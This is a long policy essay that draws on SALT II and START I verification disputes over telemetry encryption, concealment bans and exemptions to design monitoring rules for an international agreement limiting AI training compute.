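Accounts differ on when the encryption began. Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, dates large-scale encryption to 1974. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reports that the Soviet Union sent its telemetry uncoded until July 1978. That date is too late for at least one missile, because in June 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* was already discussing encrypted tests of the SS-20. The accounts could be reconciled if, as Robinson writes, Soviet engineers stopped encrypting after the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, and did not resume until tests of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile.

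The SS-18 test of 29 July 1978 made telemetry encryption a serious issue in the SALT II talks. American negotiators tried and failed that autumn to get the practice banned, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). On 21 December, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was in Geneva to settle the remaining issues with Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from another SS-18 test.

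Soviet negotiators had maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. By 22 December, Gromyko was ready to accept an obligation not to impede verification and said the commission could consider disputes about it. But Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that Gromyko had not withdrawn the claim that telemetry was irrelevant. The next day Vance told him that encryption like that of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Vance records only that Gromyko "did not contradict" him, so American officials had Gromyko's silence as evidence that he agreed with their interpretation.

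The treaty the two leaders signed in June 1979 contains the compromise. Each party may transmit telemetry however it likes, including encrypted, but may not deliberately deny it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty." The treaty does not list the measurements this covers or appoint anyone to judge whether a denial impedes verification. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss ambiguous cases, but it consisted of the two governments, so neither could get a ruling against the other.

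An American negotiator interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called this a "Catch 22." In his account, the Soviet side promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then excluded from those provisions the items the Americans wanted. He exaggerates when he calls the promise meaningless, since the signed treaty does limit launch-weight, throw-weight and warheads. But he is right that such a rule protects only information relevant to the treaty's limits.

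American officials noticed the missing list almost at once. Some told The New York Times that the Soviet Union could use the omission to keep withholding important information about new missiles. The United States tried to remedy the omission by telling the Soviet Union that the encryption on 21 December was an example of what the treaty would ban.

In April 1979 the Soviet Union encrypted an SS-18 test again. Kaiser's sources in the Carter administration were unconcerned, because the SS-18 was an old missile and the Soviets had by then accepted that the ban covered tests of new or modified ones. A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked how anyone could be sure the missile was old if some of the identifying data was encrypted. The officials answered that other sensors could recognize a familiar missile. That was probably true of the SS-18, but the answer would have been less reassuring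 for a missile that differed from an old one by 6 percent.

### Accusations and replies

The United States never ratified SALT II, although it announced that it would observe the terms. Disputes over encryption soon followed. Senator Humphrey, who opposed the treaty, cited reports in the aerospace press that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 70 percent of the telemetry from a January 1980 test of a submarine missile. A later list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gives a figure of 95 to 100 percent for some missiles, but the public could not check either figure.

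On 23 January 1984 the White House (1984) told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the telemetry provision. The White House (1985) repeated the finding on 1 February 1985, and Reagan (1985) sent Congress another report on Soviet compliance that December, with further details in a classified version. A critical article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) claimed that most arms control experts disputed the administration's main charges, including the one about encryption.

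Soviet officials rejected the complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission. When asked why engineers had concealed data from an SS-25 missile test, one Soviet commissioner reportedly denied that they had, then added that neither side was strictly bound by an unratified treaty. Soviet officials also asked the Americans which information they had been unable to pick up. The United States refused to say, because the answer would have shown the limits of its listening equipment.

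The SALT II rule had a serious flaw. To prove that encryption impedes its monitoring, a state has to explain what it needs and cannot get, which tells the other side what to hide next time. Without that explanation, its complaint is only an assertion. The same concern could stop a state from publicizing even a violation it has detected. Gertz (1986) reported that the administration had omitted a suspected throw-weight violation from its public report because the detection involved sensitive equipment. His sources were anonymous, but the motive is plausible.

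### What START I changed

The negotiators of START I, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, stopped asking whether encryption impeded anything. Article X of the treaty instead required a party to do the following for each missile flight test:

1. Broadcast all the measurements made on board, although the party could choose which ones to make.
2. Refrain from encrypting or jamming them, or sending them in a beam too narrow for the other side to intercept.
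3. Avoid storing the data in capsules that its own engineers could recover.
4. Give the other side recordings of the broadcast afterward, with the information needed to interpret them.

The rule on capsules addressed a method that Robinson had described in 1979. American officials told him the Soviet Union was developing a "tape bucket" that would drop from a missile by parachute, carrying recorded data past the listening posts. The SALT II draft did not specifically forbid this. A narrow ban on encryption would not have covered it either, because data that others cannot intercept does not need to be encrypted.

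Under START I, a party could complain about a missing or unreadable tape without explaining what its satellites could hear. The tapes supplemented interception. The NRO, which runs American spy satellites, wrote a memo during the negotiations, *Telemetry Signal Parameters*, asking above all that the Soviet Union keep its existing transmission power and signals. It wanted tapes as an enhancement, and described what it could collect under existing Soviet practices as "adequate but not robust." American analysts could compare a tape with their own recording of the same flight, which made altering a tape risky.

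The United States wanted exceptions of its own. Another memo from the NRO recommended exempting signals from satellites and other payloads after they had separated from their launch rockets. It left other agencies to decide whether a broader exemption would make it too easy for the Soviet Union to develop missiles under cover of space launches. American planning papers published by the State Department discussed letting each side withhold some data on a few flights a year if it explained why. The final treaty allowed encryption or capsules for a limited number of tests.

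New START, signed in 2010, required much less telemetry sharing than START I. It did not limit throw-weight, so the parties no longer needed telemetry to check the treaty's main limits. They agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. The exchange built some confidence, but it was a poor way to catch cheating because the testing side chose which launches to share and could pick the least revealing ones.

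### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Missile engineers broadcast telemetry because they had no better way to get data back from a missile in flight. The signal served one purpose, the armed forces owned it, and leaving it unencrypted harmed nobody's privacy. Tests were occasional, and each lasted less than an hour.

A data center runs around the clock but broadcasts almost nothing, so American satellites would collect nothing new if every company in China stopped encrypting its AI workloads. Hackers would learn a great deal, as would the staff of any cloud company whose machines the data passed through.

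Organizations encrypt for reasons unrelated to treaties. A hospital that rents AI chips has to protect its patients' records, a laboratory has to protect its model weights from theft, and a defense ministry has to protect its own secrets. Kahn anticipated this difference in 1979. He considered the SALT rule a limited case that mainly concerned governments, and was more interested in the private firms that were starting to demand encryption for their computer files.

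Most encryption protects data only while it is stored or moving across a network. Chips still have to process readable data, so the data center's operator may be able to see it. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting or isolating the data while the chips are using it. Some of Nvidia's AI chips, beginning with the H100, have this feature, which is meant to let customers use a cloud company's machines without trusting its staff. It also means a government could not learn a computation's purpose just by sending inspectors to look at the operator's screens.

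SALT II's standard therefore works badly for AI. When a missile crew began encrypting fuel-flow data that it had previously sent unencrypted, the other side had some reason for suspicion. Encryption in a data center gives no such reason, because honest operators use it everywhere.

### Four rules for encrypted workloads

The drafters of an AI agreement could copy the encryption rule in SALT II or START I, or use one of two methods that Cold War negotiators did not have. The table shows who would decide, under each option, whether encryption impedes verification.

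| Rule | What the host has to provide | Who decides that encryption "impedes" | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II exception | Nothing specific | The host first. The other party can complain, but nobody can rule on it | Claim a commercial reason |
| START-style ban with data exchange | A fixed list of records in readable form | The negotiators, when they write the list | Label a training run as something else |
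| Declared logs with recomputation | Full records of any work that inspectors select at random | The inspectors, if the host cannot produce a record or the rerun does not match | Use chips that nobody has declared |
| Hardware attestation | Signed statements from the chips | The engineers who agree in advance what the chips must report | Tamper with the hardware |

#### The SALT II exception

What this rule prohibited would depend on how the agreement defined national technical means. If the term covered only collection from outside a party's territory, as in the best of the earlier wordings, encryption inside a building would almost never impede that collection, and the rule would permit practically all encryption. If the term included hacking, as it may under the MIRI draft's definition, a bank that encrypted data to protect its customers could put its government in breach.

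The word "deliberate" would not help much, because a cloud company can truthfully say that it encrypts because its customers insist, even if one of those customers is a government with a secret training run. The rule could still be useful for radio and satellite links between data centers, which other countries can intercept with antennas. But those links also carry private data, and a government could move the traffic to a fiber-optic cable.

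#### A START-style ban with data exchange

A literal ban on encrypting AI workloads would expose patients' records and make model weights easier to steal, without giving foreign satellites anything to intercept. A more sensible version would let companies encrypt the content of their work but require them to hand over a fixed set of readable records. For every large job, these might include the chips used, the start and finish times, the electricity consumed, and whether the job was training a model or answering users. The negotiators would choose the records, which improves on START I, where the party conducting a test chose what to measure.

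Such records would be harder to check than missile tapes, because the other side would have no recording of its own to compare them with. Electricity readings might expose a host that left work out of its records, but not one that described a training run as a customer service program.

Governments would also ask for exemptions for secret work, and START I's small quota of unmonitored tests is a tempting model. It would be dangerous for AI, because engineers can pause a training run, save the weights and resume later. Suppose each country could keep 100,000 chip-hours a month secret, using H100s at half their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. One month's allowance would be

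100,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 10^14 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a training run, but six months of it would exceed the ceiling. Unlike secret missile tests, secret training in separate months can be combined into one longer run. A quota for AI would therefore have to limit total secret computing over several years, or require proof that the state had not carried any model over from one month to the next.

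#### Declared logs with recomputation

Recomputation lets inspectors test a label by repeating some of the work. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. While a model is training, the host regularly saves copies of its weights, along with the data, code and settings used between one copy and the next.
2. The host immediately gives the other party a cryptographic commitment to each record, as in the Oxford design.
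3. Inspectors choose some segments of the work at random.
4. The host decrypts those segments on computers that both sides trust. The computers repeat the work from the first saved copy and check whether they arrive at the second.

Inspectors only need to repeat a small part of the work. If the host has falsified a share f of the segments and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

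1 − (1 − f)^n

In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2.3 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. Hiding such a run in a month's records would mean falsifying about 7.7 percent of them. If the records are divided into equal segments, checking 38 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If each segment covers 1,000 chips for one hour, the inspectors need 38,000 chip-hours to check 38 of them, about half a percent of the month's total. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat the work in 38 hours.

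The calculation is encouraging, but it assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently, so even an honest record may not match its rerun exactly. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater would try to hide within that tolerance. Inspectors would also need to check that each segment starts with the weights that the previous one produced. Otherwise, a host could declare one large run as several unrelated small ones, each of which would pass.

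Storage should be manageable. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so saving it every hour for a month requires about 1.4 petabytes. A rerun also needs other numbers that the training software keeps, which could multiply that total several times, but a site with 10,000 AI chips can store this much. Work for customers is a harder problem, because repeating it means giving the trusted computers the customers' questions and documents. An agreement could require those computers to delete everything except the result, but customers would have to trust that this happened.

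Under this rule, the host can encrypt everything as long as it can decrypt whatever segment the inspectors select. If the host claims to have lost the key, that counts as failing to produce the record, and the inspectors don't have to prove that it intended to hide anything. They also reveal no intelligence by complaining, since they chose the segment at random.

#### Hardware that attests to facts

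Attestation would reveal less of the host's work. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a job starts, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the running software and signs a statement containing it. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can confirm that the statement came from a genuine chip. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that a machine is in its protected mode before they send it data.

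A treaty would need more than a statement identifying the software, because that does not give the size of a training run. Engineers would have to add an approved program that counts the operations and links the chips working on the same job. The chips could then certify, without exposing the weights or data, that no run had exceeded the ceiling.

Customers use attestation today to protect themselves from the company that runs the data center. An AI treaty has a similar problem, because the host is the party that might cheat. But a government can take chips apart in its own laboratories, and commercial systems are not designed to withstand every attack by someone with physical access. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from widely used secure processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. With a stolen key, a government could sign false attestations that looked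 genuine.

Manufacturers are also difficult to trust. China would have to rely on keys that an American company had put into its chips, and the United States would have to rely on keys in chips made in China. Joint inspection of the chips, as in the Oxford design, might help. Like other agreed monitoring, attestation misses undeclared chips.

Of the four rules, recomputation looks like the best starting point for large declared sites. It needs trusted computers and good record-keeping, but not a new generation of chips. Attestation could later reduce how much work inspectors have to see. Drafters could let a joint technical commission replace some reruns with signed statements once both sides had tried and failed to break the hardware.

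## How to word a ban on concealment, and which existing practices to exempt

Every data center has a roof that hides its chips from satellites, so a ban on concealment needs wording that permits ordinary buildings and prohibits disguises. The SALT II negotiators had the same problem with shipyards and missile silos. Their general ban left so many cases unclear that they had to add several agreed interpretations.

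### The ban, phrase by phrase

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" of compliance with its provisions.

"Deliberate" concealment could mean any cover put up on purpose, including an ordinary roof, or only a cover put up to defeat verification. The American negotiating papers in *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* show that the American and Soviet delegations were arguing about this in the autumn of 1975. The American definition covered measures that hide something or otherwise deliberately hinder verification, including measures taken during tests. The Soviet definition covered only "special measures for hiding or concealing" that a party carried out deliberately to hinder verification. Under the Soviet wording, a shipyard that had always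 worked under canvas could argue that the canvas was not a special measure.

The 1979 text dropped "special" but kept the Soviet idea that the purpose must be to hinder verification. The Americans got their reference to testing in a separate understanding. The treaty has no rule for proving a purpose, or for measures with mixed purposes, such as a canopy that keeps snow off the workers and also blocks the view from above. The parties settled one such case in advance, agreeing that the ban did not stop them from testing decoys meant to get warheads past missile defenses.

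"Impede" is weaker than "prevent," but the treaty does not define how much weaker. When covers spread over Soviet shipyards in 1974, the State Department believed that they had not prevented verification but could impede it if the pattern continued to expand. That left it unclear whether a cover that only slowed analysts down already broke the ban.

An AI agreement could instead set a numerical threshold for when a measure impedes verification. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 H100s, and the other parties can estimate the count from satellite images of its cooling equipment to within 10 percent. As many as 1,000 extra chips could go unnoticed. If each performs 5 × 10^14 operations per second, they would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. A canopy over the cooling equipment that widened the error to 40 percent could hide 4,000 extra chips, which would reach the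 ceiling in less than six days. The parties could agree that a measure impedes verification if it lets hidden chips reach the ceiling in less than, for example, two weeks.

A ban on impeding verification "by national technical means" does not cover forged sales records or locked doors, which hinder investigators and inspectors but not satellites. The phrase also leaves unclear whose satellites it means. Smoke blocks optical cameras but not radar, so it might impede one country's monitoring and not another's. A complaint can also reveal what the complaining country's sensors can see, as the telemetry dispute showed. Drafters could avoid both problems by judging every measure by its effect on satellite images that anyone can buy. Either side could then demonstrate the obstruction openly, but states would be free to use measures that defeated only the better, secret sensors.

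When a ban on concealment is tied to the treaty's own provisions, those provisions determine what a party has to leave visible. SALT II counted launchers by the type of missile they had launched in tests, so the parties specifically banned measures to hide which missile went with which launcher. The same wording would cover far more in the MIRI draft (Scher et al.), which would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility and would also restrict research into better algorithms. Hiding a room of servers or even a research office could then bear on compliance.

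### Who wanted the exemption

The concealment ban in SALT II "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The 1972 agreements had a similar sentence. By November 1975, the SALT II sentence was in the joint draft without the brackets that marked an American or Soviet proposal, so the draft does not show which side first asked for it.

Other evidence suggests that the Soviet Union sought the exemption. On 20 May 1972, six days before the two governments signed the Interim Agreement, the United States stressed in a unilateral statement that the verification article applied to submarines in port or being fitted out. It would have had little reason to do this if it had wanted to keep its own shipyards covered. The Soviet Union later relied on the exemption to defend covers over its yards. That the Soviet Union sought the exemption is still only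 an inference, since American missile crews also used covers.

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union no more than 62 modern missile submarines and 950 launchers on them. Above 740 launchers, it had to retire an older launcher for each new one, so American analysts wanted to see new submarines while they were still in the yard. In 1974 they noticed many more covers than before. According to the Heritage Foundation, critics charged that canvas and planking hid large parts of the yard at Severomorsk, near Murmansk, and that there was similar camouflage at Khabarovsk in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union replied that covering work areas was standard practice and long predated the agreement. American officials kept watching and concluded in early 1975 that the covers were no longer spreading.

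The exemption could reasonably be read as protecting covers that existed in 1972 but not new ones. However, neither government had listed the existing covers, so nobody could show from the agreement which ones were new. The Heritage Foundation thought the exemption "virtually invites circumvention" and wanted the party that covers something to prove that the activity underneath is legal.

This criticism is overstated for submarines. A finished submarine has to leave the yard, and American satellites could count it then, so the covers only delayed the count. AI chips, however, can stay in the same building for their whole working lives, so an exemption that did limited harm in 1972 could do much more in an AI agreement.

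The same governments chose openness when they destroyed weapons. *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), a set of American minutes with the agreed procedures attached, shows that the parties had to dismantle submarines "in the open", keep the launch-tube hatches open throughout, and leave a dismantled silo open for six months before filling it with earth. A state that wants credit for giving something up has its own reason to do so openly. An AI agreement could use a similar rule for retired chips, which the owner might destroy on camera before removing them from the register.

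### Shelters over missile silos

The United States also wanted to keep its practice of putting prefabricated shelters over Minuteman missile silos while crews worked on them. American officials said the shelters kept out the weather, but Soviet officials complained that they hid the work. The complaint had some substance, because the Interim Agreement limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 to 15 percent, and satellites cannot measure a covered silo. Making a silo 15 percent wider and deeper increases its volume by 52 percent, which is enough for a considerably larger missile. In 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half.

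Early that year, American analysts saw a large net over a test silo that Soviet engineers were converting. American officials objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's size. The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity, but later removed the net.

SALT II settled the matter with a separate rule banning any shelter over an intercontinental missile silo if the shelter impeded verification by national technical means. The rule omitted the word "deliberate," so a party could no longer justify such a shelter as protection from the weather. It also applied "in addition to" the general ban, so that ban's exemption for existing practices did not cover these shelters. Small shelters that left the important dimensions visible were still allowed.

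This is probably the SALT texts' most useful precedent for AI. The general ban had led to an argument about motives that neither side could win, whereas the specific rule named a structure, a place and an effect, all of which could be checked by satellite.

The INF Treaty and START I also allowed weather shelters but tied their exemptions mainly to places, such as deployment areas. A party could keep a roof over a mobile launcher at a declared base if it opened the roof when the other side exercised its right to a display. An exemption tied to places is easier to apply than one for "current practices" because nobody has to work out which practices were current when the treaty was signed.

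### When a state interferes by accident

A state can blind a sensor or block a view without meaning to. The ABM Treaty gave the Standing Consultative Commission the job of discussing unintended interference with national technical means. During the SALT II talks, the United States proposed also requiring each party to use its "best efforts" to avoid practices that unintentionally impeded verification. The final article on verification doesn't include this duty. SALT II instead added such practices to the questions the Commission would consider, so a party had to discuss an unintentional obstruction but did not have to remove it.

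Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described how the Commission worked in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). His account and the Heritage Foundation's together give the following procedure for an American complaint:

1. Intelligence analysts found something questionable, and officials studied whether it bore on an agreement.
2. A working group of the National Security Council made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise the matter.
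3. The American commissioner took it up with his Soviet counterpart in private.
4. The Soviet side could explain, supply information voluntarily or change what it was doing.
5. The United States decided whether the answer was good enough to close the matter.

Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim thought that this made the exchanges more candid and that the Commission had "worked rather well." He was defending his own institution, but one episode supports him. In 1976 the Soviet Union told the Commission, before the United States complained, that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It agreed not to begin sea trials of any more missile submarines until it had finished, and the State Department later reported that it had kept this promise.

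An incident from 1975 shows why a category for accidents is useful. American satellites were hit by intense infrared radiation from Soviet territory, and some analysts suspected lasers. The US government concluded that the radiation came from fires along broken gas pipelines and that its monitoring had not suffered. Critics pointed to reports that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as strong as that of a missile launch. If the treaty had treated every such event as a violation, American officials would have had to either make a serious accusation on disputed evidence or ignore the event.

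The procedure was slow. American satellites detected about 150 unexplained new silos in 1973. The Soviet Union said they were for launch control, and the United States did not close the discussion until early 1977. Many prohibited training runs could start and finish in that time. An AI commission would need permanent staff who could answer within days, and a host that needed longer would have to provide other evidence in the meantime, such as power readings.

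### What the 2025 draft leaves out

Scher and colleagues do not explain why their draft omits the exemption, but a fair argument for omitting it is that data center designs change quickly and a state could defend almost any cover as customary, as the Soviet Union did with its shipyards. However, the draft also does not define "deliberate", and the two omissions together make four ordinary features of the industry harder to judge.

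A plain roof is the easiest case, because no government would seriously claim that it breaks the agreement, even though it hides the chips. Features that go a little beyond a roof are harder to judge. For example, a screen might muffle cooling fans and also hide how many there are. An exemption for current construction practices would protect the screen if such screens were already common. Under the draft, the owner would have to argue that the screen was meant to reduce noise.

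A private power plant keeps a site's electricity use out of the local utility's records. A company may want one because a grid connection would take years. But a gas plant's turbines, fuel lines and exhaust heat are easy to detect from above. Building one may therefore make grid data harder to collect and satellite monitoring easier, and the draft does not explain how to weigh these effects against each other.

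Unnamed tenants are a problem mainly because the draft's definition includes cyber collection. A landlord who keeps a tenant's name secret does not impede satellites but might impede hacking. It would be clearer to exempt leases from the concealment ban and require landlords to give tenants' names to the agreement's technical body in confidence.

Other parts of the draft give commercial secrecy some protection. The technical body must take precautions with the industrial secrets it receives, a rule with a precedent in nuclear safeguards, and it may use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centers. Both rules concern information that the body collects itself, so they do not settle whether a company may keep its floor plans from foreign intelligence agencies. The ban's vagueness also affects the whistleblower rules, which protect people who report "concealed chips"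 in good faith, because an engineer who sees a new canopy cannot know whether to report it.

### Three tests and three invented cases

A ban can depend on a measure's purpose, its effect, or whether it appears on a list. SALT II's general ban depends on purpose, while its rule on silo shelters depends on effect. A closed list might prohibit covers over cooling equipment, false building exteriors and camouflage nets, and permit everything else.

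In the first case, a company puts solar panels over the cooling units of a declared data center to save money, and foreign analysts can no longer count the units. In the second, a ministry installs 10,000 undeclared chips in a disused aluminum smelter and releases the heat through the old chimneys. In the third, officials order a declared site to switch off its cooling fans whenever a foreign satellite passes, but a second satellite they do not know about records the fans running.

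| Case | Purpose test | Effect test | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels over cooling units | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Chips in a smelter | Banned, if others can prove the purpose | Banned | Allowed, because the exterior is genuine |
| Fans switched off for a satellite | Banned, if the order leaks | Allowed, because the trick failed | Allowed |

The purpose test gives the fairest results, but it depends on evidence that the other side rarely has. The ministry could claim that it chose the smelter for its cheap power connection. The effect test needs less evidence, but it treats the solar company as a violator and clears anyone who tries to conceal something and fails. The closed list is the easiest to follow but also the easiest to evade, since builders can read it before they design anything. The ministry would still be breaking its duty to declare the chips, whichever test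 applied to the smelter.

These faults suggest using each test for a different decision. A measure's effect could determine when a state has to explain it or make up for it, and its purpose could determine whether the state has broken the agreement. A list would then help both sides by identifying measures that normally need an explanation, but a measure missing from the list would not automatically be allowed.

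### Sites that predate the agreement

Most large data centers would predate an AI agreement, and rebuilding them so that foreign satellites could monitor them would be expensive. SALT II faced a similar problem with missile launchers. It required launchers built or converted after the treaty took effect to show from the outside whether they were for missiles with multiple warheads, but it exempted programs already under way at signature. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, different kinds of silo looked much alike, so the parties made up for the exemption by counting every launcher there as a multiple-warhead launcher.

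An AI agreement could require a baseline declaration. Soon after the agreement took effect, each party would list its existing large sites, along with any covers or other features that might hinder satellites. Only the listed features would be exempt. The declaration would provide a record of what was current on a given date, which was missing at the Soviet shipyards. SALT II had a comparable record for weapons, an agreed database that the parties were to update at each regular session of the Commission. However, a state could list covers it did not yet have, to reserve the right to build them. Dated satellite images would expose some of these false entries.

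A cut-off date would exempt whatever existed, or was under construction, on that date. If it were the day of signature, companies would rush to put up covers while diplomats were still negotiating. SALT II avoided a similar rush by counting missile types as new or existing as of 1 May 1979, seven weeks before the two leaders signed the treaty. The parties would also have to define "under construction" by something visible. The 1974 procedures did this for submarines by defining the start of sea trials as the moment a submarine first left the harbor under its own power. For a data center, the equivalent might be the arrival of its main electrical transformers.

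A transition period would let owners keep existing covers for a fixed time before removing them. SALT II set short deadlines for some changes, including eight months to dismantle or destroy twelve launchers at a Soviet test range. A year or two would be more realistic for large buildings. A state could use that time to finish a prohibited run under a permitted cover, so exempt sites would need temporary power meters or visits from the start.

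The three options work best together. A cut-off date determines which features qualify, a declaration records them, and a transition period ends the exemption. The counting rule from Derazhnya and Pervomaysk would give owners a reason to act before the transition period ends. For example, the owner of a covered site with a 50-megawatt power supply might declare 20,000 H100s. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that supply could run 50,000, so the other parties could treat the site as holding 50,000 until the owner removed the cover or let inspectors count the chips.

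### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. It assumes the agreement defines national technical means as collection from outside a party's territory, airspace and networks.

> 1. No Party shall use, or attempt to use, any measure for the purpose of preventing another Party from detecting a covered chip cluster, or estimating its size, by national technical means.
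>
> 2. If a Party's measure impedes such detection or estimation without that purpose, the Party shall, within five days of a request, supply information that makes up for the loss. Within 60 days it shall change the measure or agree to continue supplying the information.
>
> 3. The measures listed in the Annex are presumed to impede detection or estimation unless the Party using them shows otherwise. The Commission may amend the Annex.
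>
> 4. Ordinary walls, roofs and weather protection do not breach this Article. Withholding customers' names or the content of their work from the public does not breach it either.
>
> 5. For 18 months after entry into force, paragraph 2 does not require a Party to change a feature that existed on [date], if the Party declares the feature within 60 days. During those 18 months the Party shall supply power readings from the site, and other Parties may count the site as holding as many chips as its power supply can run.

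Paragraph 1 covers attempts, so it applies to the officials who switched off the fans. Proving a purpose from satellite images alone would be difficult, but if a government repeatedly refused to comply with paragraph 2, the other governments would have good grounds to infer one.

Paragraph 2 takes up the American "best efforts" proposal of 1975 and adds deadlines. The solar company could keep its panels if it supplied meter readings or let inspectors count the cooling units. The paragraph works best against covers that appear during construction, because a large cluster could complete a run within the five days.

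The Annex in paragraph 3 might start with covers over cooling equipment, nets, false exteriors and the reuse of heavy industrial buildings for computing. The last entry would have applied to the smelter. Because the Commission could amend the list, the parties would not have to ratify a new treaty each time a builder found another way to hide a site. Each government would need a veto over additions, or the others could use the Annex to expose sites unrelated to the agreement. Security shielding and buried sites would need separate entries, because both can have legitimate purposes and a host may be unable to remove them.

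Paragraph 4 lets parties keep information from the public but not from the technical body, which would still receive whatever the agreement required them to declare. The word "ordinary" will cause disputes. A list of standard designs would reduce them, but it would need regular updates.

The exemption in paragraph 5 is deliberately less generous than the one in SALT. It ends after 18 months and applies only to declared sites. A government with a secret data center would have to either declare it or lose the defense that its covers were there before the agreement.

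## Security measures that protect model weights and also hide activity

A state that complies with every limit still has to stop foreign agencies and criminals from copying its AI models. Some of the security measures it would use, such as shielded walls and a small, vetted staff, could also help a state hide violations of the agreement. A ban on concealment therefore has to allow these measures when they are needed for security, without letting states use security as an excuse for concealment.

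### What theft does to an agreement

A ceiling on training runs limits how states make powerful models, but it does not prevent the theft of a model that has already been trained. Training a trillion-weight model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, would take a site with 10,000 H100s about 23 days. A thief could copy the finished weights, which occupy two terabytes, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours.

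Foreign governments that count chips might never notice someone running a stolen copy of the model. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and the MIRI draft does not require monitoring of clusters of 16 H100s or fewer. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model in compressed form. Harack and colleagues write that making small changes to a trained model takes little computing, so governments could hardly regulate that work once the weights had spread. The victim cannot recall a stolen copy, and Kurosaki notes that thieves can remove its safeguards.

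International law gives the victim little help when a model is copied. Copying leaves the original working normally, so Kurosaki thinks it falls outside any rule that requires damage or loss of function. The British rule against coercion does not cover it either, because losing a model does not force a government to change its policy. Parties to an AI agreement could fill this gap by promising not to acquire or run each other's restricted models without consent. But that promise would not bind criminals or states outside the agreement, so hosts would still need good security.

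### How strong the security has to be

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the scale usually used to rate how well model weights are protected. It has five security levels, each designed to defend against a more capable attacker than the last. Security Level 3 (SL3) covers attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) translates it into 262 controls that a company could adopt within six to 12 months.

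SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a first draft and covers only measures with long lead times, such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that companies could use proven technology to build SL5 data centers today, if those sites only run finished models.

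The American government has not yet settled its own security standard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the computers and the data on them but leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power, cooling and staff to later work. Foreign observers rely most on those features, so negotiators still have a chance to make the security rules compatible with monitoring.

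### What outsiders would lose

The table shows how the main measures would affect foreign monitoring. The first four come from the SL5 draft. The fifth comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect the techniques that improve AI models.

| Measure | What it protects against | What foreign monitors lose | What they can still learn |
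|---|---|---|---|
| Radio shielding and windowless rooms | Reading signals that leak from equipment | Signals from inside the building | The building's size, cooling and heat |
| Conditioned power supply | Inferring the work from fluctuations on the power line | Fine detail of the power load | Total electricity use |
| No connection to outside networks | Remote theft | Remote access to job records | Anything visible from outside |
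| Vetted, closely monitored staff | Spies and disloyal employees | Most human sources, some whistleblowers | What inspectors see under escort |
| Limits on staff travel and communication | Leaks of research ideas | Clues from specialists' movements and contacts | Who has stopped traveling or publishing |
| Secrecy about location | Physical attack | The site's existence, if it is small | Large sites, from their power and cooling |

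The first five measures hide very little from satellites. Keeping a site's location secret would hide more, but it works poorly for the largest sites. Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026).

Restricting staff access to information probably does the most damage to monitoring. Laboratories have good reasons to do it. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* recounts how an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets after he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. But a rule that keeps employees from learning secrets also keeps them from learning about violations. If 300 people know about a secret run and each has a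 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. If the laboratory divides up the work so that only 50 know, the chance falls to about 39 percent.

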